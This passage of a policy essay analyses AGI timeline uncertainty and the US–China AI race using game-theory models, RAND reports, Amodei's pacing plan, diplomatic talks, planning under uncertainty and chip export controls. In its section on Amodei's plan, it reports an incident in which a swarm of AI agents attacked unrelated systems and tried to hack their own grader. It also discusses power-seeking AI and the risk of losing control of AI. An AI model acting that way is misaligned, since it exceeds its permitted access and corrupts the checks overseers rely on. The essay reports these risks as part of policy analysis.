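The critique works best against promises too vague to check, such as Altman's talk of a "glorious future", and less well against forecasters who publish probabilities for particular years and then grade themselves. According to the critique, deep hype places its promises in the distant future, but several of the dates being discussed in late 2026 fall within the next two years. If 2027 and 2028 pass without automated AI research and the same people postpone their dates by the same number of years, the critique will look much stronger.

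If the critique is right about motives, that is a reason to disregard the forecasts, but it doesn't show that AGI will arrive later.

### Doubt about early dates and late ones

A forecaster who becomes less sure of a median date for AGI should usually spread the probability toward both earlier and later dates, although people often treat the unreliability of AGI forecasts as a reason to expect it late. The table shows how a forecast made at the end of 2026 with a median of 2040, a wait of 14 years, changes as the forecaster's confidence falls. The figures are based on a bell curve for the logarithm of the wait, which allows a long tail of late dates.

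| Range that contains 80% of the probability | Chance of AGI within 3 years | Chance of a wait over 42 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 27 years | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 to 50 years | 6% | 14% |
| 2 to 96 years | 15% | 23% |

The median is the same in every row. A forecaster who moved from the first row to the last would have learned nothing new about AI, but would now have to take seriously both the chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and the chance that it doesn't arrive for most of a lifetime. Erdil's actual forecast has roughly this shape, with a late median but a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

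The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve, and uncertainty alone can't show that the chance of AGI before 2030 should be 15% instead of 5%. Someone who thinks AGI needs several inventions in sequence has a reason to choose a lower figure, and someone who accepts METR's reading of Anthropic has a reason to choose a higher one. But a sceptic who gives AGI before 2030 almost no chance needs a forecast as narrow as the one in the first row, and would have to defend that precision against the same objections that make early dates doubtful.

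## When rival countries should race and when they should hold back

A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive still has to decide how fast to develop AI, and the right pace depends partly on what its rival does. If the government correctly believes that its rival is racing, speeding up may be the least bad choice. But a government that speeds up because it mistakenly believes its rival is racing may cause the rival to start.

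Political scientists call this second problem a security dilemma. One state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind, so both can end up in more danger although neither wanted a fight. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is often the case with AI. A model that finds the weak points in its own country's power grid can find them in a rival's grid too. Chip controls are another example. Washington describes them as protection, and Beijing responded by hurrying to build its own supply chain.

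### An invented game

Suppose two identical states each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are made up and only illustrate which beliefs matter. Being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second is worth 0. If both states hold back, they develop AGI slowly and share the benefits, worth 60 to each. If there is a disaster, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control, both lose 100. Without a disaster, a state that races alone comes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of being first.

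In the lower-risk version, the chance of disaster is 10% when one state races and 30% when both do. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The state that holds back has a 90% chance of getting nothing and a 10% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is −10. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. In the higher-risk version, the chances of disaster are 30% when one state races and 50% when both do.

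| A state's choice | Lower risk, rival holds back | Lower risk, rival races | Higher risk, rival holds back | Higher risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −10 | 60 | −30 |
| Race | 80 | 5 | 40 | −25 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if they both kept quiet. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because a state that trusted its rival's promise would gain 20 by breaking its own.

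At the higher risk, each state does best by copying its rival, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. Neither state wants to cheat on an agreement, but each will race if it is sure enough that the other will. Holding back gains 20 if the rival also holds back and loses 5 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice whenever the rival is more than 20% likely to hold back. On these numbers, a state could sensibly hold back even if it strongly distrusted its rival.

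The two versions differ in the danger that a single racing state creates. When its rival is holding back, a state gains from racing only if that danger is below 20%. The threshold rises if joint restraint is less valuable. If joint restraint were worth 30 instead of 60, perhaps because a slower pace delayed cures for common diseases, a state would accept a risk of up to 35%. People who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing if one of them fears AI more or is less willing to wait for its benefits.

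In this game, better safety methods might lead two states that had been holding back to start racing. Cutting the risks from 30% and 50% to 10% and 30% would improve the result of a race from −25 to 5, but it would also turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Adding the date

So far both states have known that AGI is within reach. Suppose instead that it is within reach with probability *q*, that both states get nothing if it isn't, and that racing costs 10 in money and lost opportunities either way. In the lower-risk version, a state whose rival holds back gets 80*q* − 10 by racing and 60*q* by holding back, so racing is better only if *q* is above 1/2. If the rival races, the state gets 5*q* − 10 by racing and −10*q* by holding back, so racing is better only if *q* is above 2/3.

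| Chance that AGI is within reach | If the rival holds back: race, hold back | If the rival races: race, hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22, 24 | −8, −4 | Hold back |
| 60% | 38, 36 | −7, −6 | The opposite of the rival's choice |
| 80% | 54, 48 | −6, −8 | Race |

The middle row is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Each state wants to be the only one racing, so each has a reason to look as if it will never back down. If both are convincing, either one backs down anyway, or both race and each ends up worse off than if it had backed down.

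In the higher-risk version, the same penalty removes any reason to race, even if AGI is certainly within reach. Matching a racing rival gained a country only 5, which is less than the penalty of 10.

Doubt about the date therefore counts against racing, because a country that races makes a certain sacrifice for a prize it may not get. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that something well beyond AGI will exist before 2028. On these invented payoffs, a government that believed the panel would hold back, and one that believed the AI Futures Project might race or hold back.

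### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a more general version of this game. Two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

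A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If *c* is the larger side, they are in a coordination game, and joint restraint is stable once they reach it.

Suppose that winning (*A*) is worth 100, losing (*B*) is worth 0 and the slower country wins one time in ten. Accelerating alone is then worth 40, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the danger lowers each one's payoff by more than 40. If the slower country won four times in ten, accelerating alone would be worth only 10. A government that wants restraint can therefore encourage it without convincing its rival that AGI is extremely dangerous. It can make losing less bad, for example by promising to share the benefits, or show that speed matters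 less than its rival thinks.

In this model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country always wants to match a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second racer made disaster more likely, and in the invented game it can. If a lone racer creates a 10% risk of disaster there, a second state should join only if the total risk would stay below 40%. Abraham and colleagues also consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but an uncertain date and a fixed cost were enough to produce it in the table above.

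### Racing over many years

Countries choose their pace repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues also model the game as a series of rounds. Each round has a probability *p* of ending without AGI, and the countries collect the ordinary profits of AI in the meantime. Each earns *C* if both are careful and *D* if both hurry, while a country that hurries alone earns *F*. The game ends when one of them develops AGI.

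If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it, joint restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big((0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big) < C-F$$

With the figures used above and a danger cost of 20, the bracket equals 20. Careful development then has to yield at least 2.2 more per round than hurrying alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 20 more if the chance is 50%. Even the smaller requirement looks hard to meet, because hurrying appears to be profitable before AGI arrives. The leading American labs' revenue has grown several-fold in a year.

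Restraint has better prospects if each country can respond to what the other did. Under a "grim trigger", both go slowly until one of them cheats, and after that both accelerate for good. Rearranging the report's condition, a country keeps the agreement if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)+c > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)+p(F-D)$$

The left side is what a country that cheats eventually loses, and the right side is what it gains immediately. The next table includes the earlier figures and adds invented profits of 5 when both countries are careful, 4 when both hurry, and 8 for a country that hurries alone.

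| Chance of AGI in each round | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 30% | 22.3 | 14.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 21 | 22 | No |

The rows differ only in how soon the countries expect AGI. An agreement that is safe while AGI seems distant can collapse as AGI approaches, because a country that cheats and wins in the next round is never punished. This is a reason to negotiate early. It also means a report of sudden progress, such as METR's in November, can weaken an agreement even if neither country's intentions have changed.

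However, not knowing exactly when artificial general intelligence will arrive helps countries keep an agreement to hold back, because a country that cheats could still lose the benefits of later cooperation. If both countries knew which round would be the last, neither could be punished for cheating in it, so both would cheat. Knowing that, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier round.

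All of this assumes that a country notices when its rival cheats and that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared incentives to cooperate are of little use unless the United States and China can check on each other.

### The arguments against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason to race to superintelligence is also a reason to hold back. Countries would race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If they are right, a rival has a reason to risk war rather than lose. A system strong enough to subdue a superpower might also escape its builders' control, or let a few of them take power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the risks are high enough to put the two countries in a trust dilemma, in which each should prefer joint restraint if it can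 rely on the other.

This argument is strong against people who expect the winner to dominate the world, but much weaker against officials such as David Sacks, who want American companies to win customers. A contest for market share gives China little reason to start a war, but it can still lead companies to cut corners on safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* adds the practical objections that a race leaves less time and money for research on keeping AI under control, and that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. Theft could also erase the advantage that a country took those risks to gain. The two philosophers later wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent opinions.

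The first of the three risks that Rendall and colleagues identify is that the United States might lose the race. By itself this is a weak reason not to race, since a country that stays out can lose too. It becomes a good reason if China would not have raced otherwise, because then the United States would be starting a race it might lose. This argument would fail if China were already committed to racing, but it has some force given the evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI and in no great hurry.

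The second risk is war. Generals can count missiles and aircraft but cannot reliably measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. One side might already have secretly compromised the other's systems. Faster military AI would also leave less time to think, and a country falling behind might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status could already lead to conflict.

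Either power seems unlikely to attack the other over AI today. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily reckless. That could change if one country were visibly in an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might accept such a risk again to prevent a permanent defeat.

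The third risk is losing control of the AI. Teams can build a powerful system faster if they don't check whether it will do what they want, so the least careful team has an advantage. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several groups can each take a dangerous step and one that misjudges it goes ahead, even if all the others judge it correctly. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

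This is the most important of the three risks, because the loser of the race suffers as much as the winner. It is also the hardest to estimate. Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI that seeks power may fail to get it, so the survey result doesn't show whether a lone racer's risk is nearer 10% or 30%, and the outcome of the game depends on which it is.

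### The case for racing

A country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in the lower-risk game. Washington can't see what Chinese labs do with their chips, and if only honest governments obeyed a treaty, a dishonest one would get AGI first. Someone who thinks China will race anyway has a straightforward argument for racing too, even if they recognize the danger. The argument fails only if a second racer adds a great deal to the risk.

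Aschenbrenner wants America to be well ahead so that it has time to work on safety. He also thinks a lead would help produce an agreement, because Washington could negotiate from strength and then supervise an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he skips the difficult steps. China would have to watch America pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety after it had won. This last doubt is partly about Trump's administration and might not apply to later ones, but the doubt about China would apply under any administration. Even so, a country with a moderate lead might still get better terms than one with no lead.

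In "Racing toward clarity", her chapter of RAND's volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter among works suggesting that AI would be less prone than human leaders to emotion and faulty reasoning, which would mean fewer wars caused by misperception. AGI might also help to monitor arms-control agreements. If the most dangerous years are those in which nobody knows what AGI can do or who will have it, developing it faster would shorten that period.

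In the game's terms, Kreps's argument is that racing could reduce the risk of one kind of disaster. That is possible, and people who assume that slower is always safer should take it seriously. But racing would make the situation clearer only if both governments could see the result. AGI may arrive inside a company, without an agreed test for it, and faster development would give a rival less time to find out what had happened. Greater stability between governments would also not help keep the AI under control.

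Delay also harms people by postponing the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, a year's delay might lead to millions of deaths, so supporters of restraint have to show that it prevents something worse. The danger of a catastrophe for everyone could justify a year's delay, but vague unease about technology could not.

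Another proposal is to deter racing by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to disable a rival's project before it can give the rival control. If the threat halved the value of being first in the lower-risk game, a lone racer's payoff would fall from 80 to 35, and holding back would be better. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could disable a project, while strikes on data centres could start a nuclear war. A state would also need to know when its rival was getting close, and a false alarm could cause the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

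### How much time the American lead can buy

Most estimates measure the American lead in months. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months or more, and *AI 2027*'s forecast of about six months has held up well. Comparisons of public models may understate the lead because American labs have stronger systems they haven't released, though a Chinese lab could be holding something back too. America's lead in compute is much larger, so its overall lead may grow if AI research comes to depend more on running huge numbers of automated researchers.

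If the leading country slows down alone, it can delay a dangerous AI capability by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose American labs would reach such a capability in 12 months and Chinese labs in 18. American restraint could delay its arrival by at most six months, because Chinese labs would still reach it in month 18, and using all six months would mean giving up the lead.

Anthropic says, however, that Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models. To the extent that this is true, an American slowdown would also slow China and gain more than six months. Theft of a finished model would reduce the time gained.

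### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The incident did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

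He thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders check. His plan has three steps:

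1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A year or two is longer than a six-month lead can provide, so the plan needs either the third step or a longer lead. Amodei wants both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are consistent, because in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 tighter controls give America a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much time as he wants to spend. But they also work against each other, as in a security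 dilemma, because a proposal to slow down together looks less generous to Beijing if it comes with a plan to keep China permanently behind.

The November essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced models. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller experiments continued.

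The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other labs and Anthropic's own researchers were still working. The group argues that a short American lead leaves too little time for safety unless the United States also reaches a deal with China, and the estimate supports that view. The delay may still be useful as a signal, since the company gave something up and showed that a leading lab could wait.

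Amodei's critics say that slowing down would help China. The Trump administration opposes regulation partly for this reason. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The critics are right about a long slowdown by America alone, which would put China ahead and might not prevent a disaster. Their argument is weaker against a delay that is shorter than America's lead, or one that China matches.

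Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes Amodei's acceptance of the race with China. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He argues that energy, factories and alliances also matter, and that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them, nobody should assume the United States will still control it.

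A slowdown that binds every lab tends to preserve the labs' current ranking, and Anthropic is at or near the top. But Anthropic would also lose revenue from models it released later, so its self-interest doesn't settle whether the proposal is sincere. The proposal's merits depend mostly on whether China can be brought in.

### What the talks with China have produced

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed AI only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned technological competition. But they agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* noted in July 2026. These would be the first such talks since Trump returned to office.

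The talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. A Chinese report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

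During Xi's state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

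A channel for reporting AI incidents could be valuable. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Bessent has said that either side should be able to quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But as of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

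The channel also does little to discourage racing. A government can use it to report an accident, but not to check how fast the other is developing AI. Xinhua's announcement mentions no limits on training and no inspections. In RAND's model, restraint over many rounds depends on detecting cheating, which a hotline can't do.

Trump and Xi met again in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This agreement addresses one of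 the routes to war that worry Rendall and colleagues. But they doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether an officer was making a decision or just approving a machine's.

New American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations at the same time, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Washington was negotiating about the dangers of AI while trying to limit China's ability to build it. A government that doubts the talks will succeed can reasonably do both, but its rival will see the restrictions more clearly than the reasons for them.

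Some cooperation doesn't require either side to slow down. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason. Sharing these methods would be useful even in a race, but it might also make racing more tempting by making AI less dangerous.

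An agreement on pace would need more verification. The two governments could start by telling each other about very large training runs, which use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide completely. Later they might admit inspectors to data centres, much as Amodei wants labs to admit evaluators. Such checks would become less reliable as better algorithms reduced the hardware needed for dangerous systems, so an agreement based on counting chips would give the governments more time but would not last indefinitely.

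## How a country should plan when it does not know the date

Governments have to commit money to data centres, power stations and chip factories years before they can know whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2058. A country that expects AGI within three years might put its best chips and engineers into a few huge training projects. One that expects it to take decades would probably do better to get existing AI into its hospitals, factories and armed forces first.

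Planners usually choose between plans by expected value. They estimate how well each plan would turn out for each possible date of AGI's arrival, multiply each result by the probability of that date, and pick the plan with the highest total. Insurers can do this because they have records of thousands of house fires. No such records exist for AGI, so planners face deep uncertainty, meaning informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model used to estimate them.

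RAND ran a series of exercises on how Washington should respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

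Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still be able to agree on a plan if it does tolerably well whichever of them is right. One way to find such a plan is to compare regret, which is the gap between how well a plan does under a given date and how well the best plan for that date would have done. The planner works out each plan's largest regret across the possible dates and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, and it can be used without estimating how likely each date is.

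### A worked example

Suppose a country can choose among three plans. Under "frontier first", it puts most of its money, chips and talent into building the most capable model. Under "diffusion first", it puts most of them into spreading today's AI through the economy and the armed forces. Under a mixed plan, it divides them between the two goals. AGI may come early (before 2030), midway (between 2030 and 2044) or late (from 2045 on, if at all). The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

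| Plan | AGI early | AGI midway | AGI late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier first | 80 | 60 | 30 | 50, if AGI is late |
| Diffusion first | 20 | 60 | 80 | 60, if AGI is early |
| Mixed | 60 | 65 | 65 | 20, if AGI is early |

If AGI comes early, a country that put diffusion first gets 20 when it could have had 80, so its regret is 60. The mixed plan is the best of the three only if AGI comes midway, but its regret is never more than 20. A country that follows the regret rule should therefore choose the mixed plan.

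Expected value gives a different answer for different beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes early, and split the rest evenly between midway and late. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{frontier first: } 45+35p \qquad \text{diffusion first: } 70-50p \qquad \text{mixed: } 65-5p$$

The frontier-first plan has the highest expected payoff if *p* is above 50%, and the diffusion-first plan does if *p* is below about 11%. Between those values, the mixed plan is best.

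Real forecasts fall on both sides of these thresholds. The Metaculus crowd's median of April 2030 puts *p* just under 50%, where frontier first and the mixed plan are almost equally good. The expert panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a government that trusted them would put diffusion first. A government that trusted the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates would probably put the frontier first. These three reputable forecasts therefore lead to three different policies, but a government using the regret rule would choose the mixed plan whichever of them it trusted.

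### How the example could mislead

The result depends heavily on the mixed plan's payoff of 60 when AGI comes early. That number is reasonable only if a country that puts in half the effort gets most of the benefit, even if it comes second. People who expect an intelligence explosion would reject it, because they think a country that comes second by a few months may get almost nothing. If the payoff were below 32, the mixed plan would not have the highest expected value at any *p*. If it were below 30, frontier first would have the smallest worst-case regret.

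The regret rule also has a defect, because adding a plan that it rejects can change which plan it recommends. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would yield 120 if AGI came early and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule would never recommend it. But adding it to the list raises the mixed plan's largest regret from 20 to 60, because the country could now have had 120 if AGI came early. Frontier first then becomes the recommended plan, because its largest regret is still 50. An official who wants frontier spending could therefore get it by proposing something more extreme.

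Ignoring probabilities can be wasteful as well. If everyone agreed that the chance of an early arrival was 1%, choosing the mixed plan over diffusion first would lower the expected payoff by about 4.5 points to guard against that small chance. Comparing plans by regret is most useful when people disagree widely about the probabilities, as they do now.

The table also ignores the effect a country's plan can have on the date. A country that spends heavily on the frontier may bring AGI forward and may prompt its rival to do the same. The payoff of 80 assumes that the country keeps control of what it builds. If rushing created a one-in-four chance of a disaster worth −100, the expected payoff of frontier first when AGI came early would fall to 35. The mixed plan would then do better under every date, unless it carried much of the same risk.

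RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues for paying most attention to the hardest cases. It gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which ended the Biden administration's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind such shocks, but they mostly failed to plan for the worst forms these might take. For AGI, a government can write a detailed plan for an arrival in 2028 at little cost, whatever the date turns out to be, but spending as if 2028 were certain would be very expensive if AGI came in 2050.

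### Eight possible worlds

A planner is uncertain about more than the date. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, set out a planning method that considers eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

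They recommend that a government pick the world it thinks most likely as its base case and test every major policy against it. It should then check which policies also work in other worlds, which ones it could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. It should also prepare for the most dangerous world, in which superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, even if it thinks that world unlikely. Hedging this way means giving up some of the best possible result in exchange for protection against the worst.

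Planners who use this method should be careful about multiplying the probabilities, because the answers affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if America reached superintelligence, China would start racing "overnight". Someone who gives superintelligence a 30% chance, copying being hard 50% and a Chinese race 40% would get a 6% chance of the most dangerous world by multiplying them. But if a Chinese race were 80% likely whenever superintelligence was within reach, the chance would be 12%.

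Choosing a base case also carries a risk, because officials get attached to it. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides experts into "sprinters", who think AGI is imminent, "marathoners", who expect AI to change one industry after another, and "skeptics", who expect a bubble. He advised Washington to follow the marathoners for the time being, because they could most easily scale their efforts up or down. Another of his reasons was that AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that judgment much harder to defend, so by his own reasoning the government should at least reconsider its base case.

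### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are worth more if AGI is near. They leave Chinese labs with fewer chips in the short run, and China can't quickly replace them. But over time the controls also give Chinese companies a protected market and a strong reason to build their own chips.

An invented example shows how the balance might change. Suppose China could buy 100 units of computing power a year from abroad without controls, and 30 with them, through smuggling and loopholes. Its own factories make 10 units in the first year. Their output grows 20% a year without controls, and faster with them because Chinese customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

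| Years after the start | No controls | Controls, domestic output grows 40% a year | Controls, domestic output grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 117 | 57 | 71 |
| 5 | 125 | 84 | 135 |
| 8 | 143 | 178 | 460 |

If AGI arrives within three years, the controls work well in both cases. If it arrives in the eighth year, the controls will have left China with more computing power than it would have had without them. When they stop helping depends on how much they speed up Chinese production, which is the two sides' main dispute. If the controls didn't speed it up at all, they would help indefinitely.

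The example covers only controls on chips. Controls on chip-making equipment slow the growth of China's own chip output, so they should stay useful longer. A government unsure of the date could reasonably control the equipment more strictly than the chips.

Beliefs about AGI have affected American chip policy. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the Biden administration leaned towards restrictions because it assumed that AGI was possible and that a Chinese victory would have irreversible consequences. Amodei and Chhabra of Anthropic still argue for tight controls, while Nvidia and other companies say that lost sales deprive American firms of the revenue they need to stay ahead. JPMorganChase adds that China's hold on critical minerals makes Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. *Beyond the Benchmarks* describes current American policy as "all-weather"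 because it no longer depends on a single assumption about how AI will develop.

In the most dangerous world, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls as far as they can be enforced. They think chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China developed its own complete alternative to American chips and the software that runs on them. If China kept up by stealing or imitating models instead, controls would still gain some time.

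Chinese chipmakers gained ground in their home market in 2026. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts expected Chinese suppliers to take 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, although the company admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

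These figures are shares of a market that both governments have partly closed to Nvidia. Huawei could have 90% of that market and still produce far fewer chips than Chinese labs want. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that it couldn't make enough to meet demand. That chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, and Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

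The best guide to output is still the estimate Anthropic cites, which puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that year. If Nvidia's tripled, Huawei's would rise by 50% even as its share halved. But on these numbers China has not come close to replacing the computing power that export controls deny it. That supports keeping the controls if AGI might arrive before 2030, but it is weak evidence about the late 2030s.

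Ending the controls might not produce the outcomes in the "no controls" column either. Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200, so Chinese chipmakers would keep much of their protected market whatever Washington did. This weakens the claim that American controls drive Chinese self-reliance. It also weakens the case for easing the controls, since Beijing might not let its companies buy the extra chips.

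### Frontier or diffusion

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued for a frontier-first strategy in a January 2025 memo to the president. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calls for "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

People who prefer diffusion usually appeal to history. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, points out that nobody owned electricity. Countries profited from it through decades of engineering, and using it well mattered more than inventing it first. He worries that America will build the best models and then fail to put them to work. OpenAI, which has good reason to favour the frontier, similarly argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often altered the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples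 is the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude. Inventors developed it for trading ships, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

Mitre (2025), of RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that for armed forces, too, being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. He drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd.

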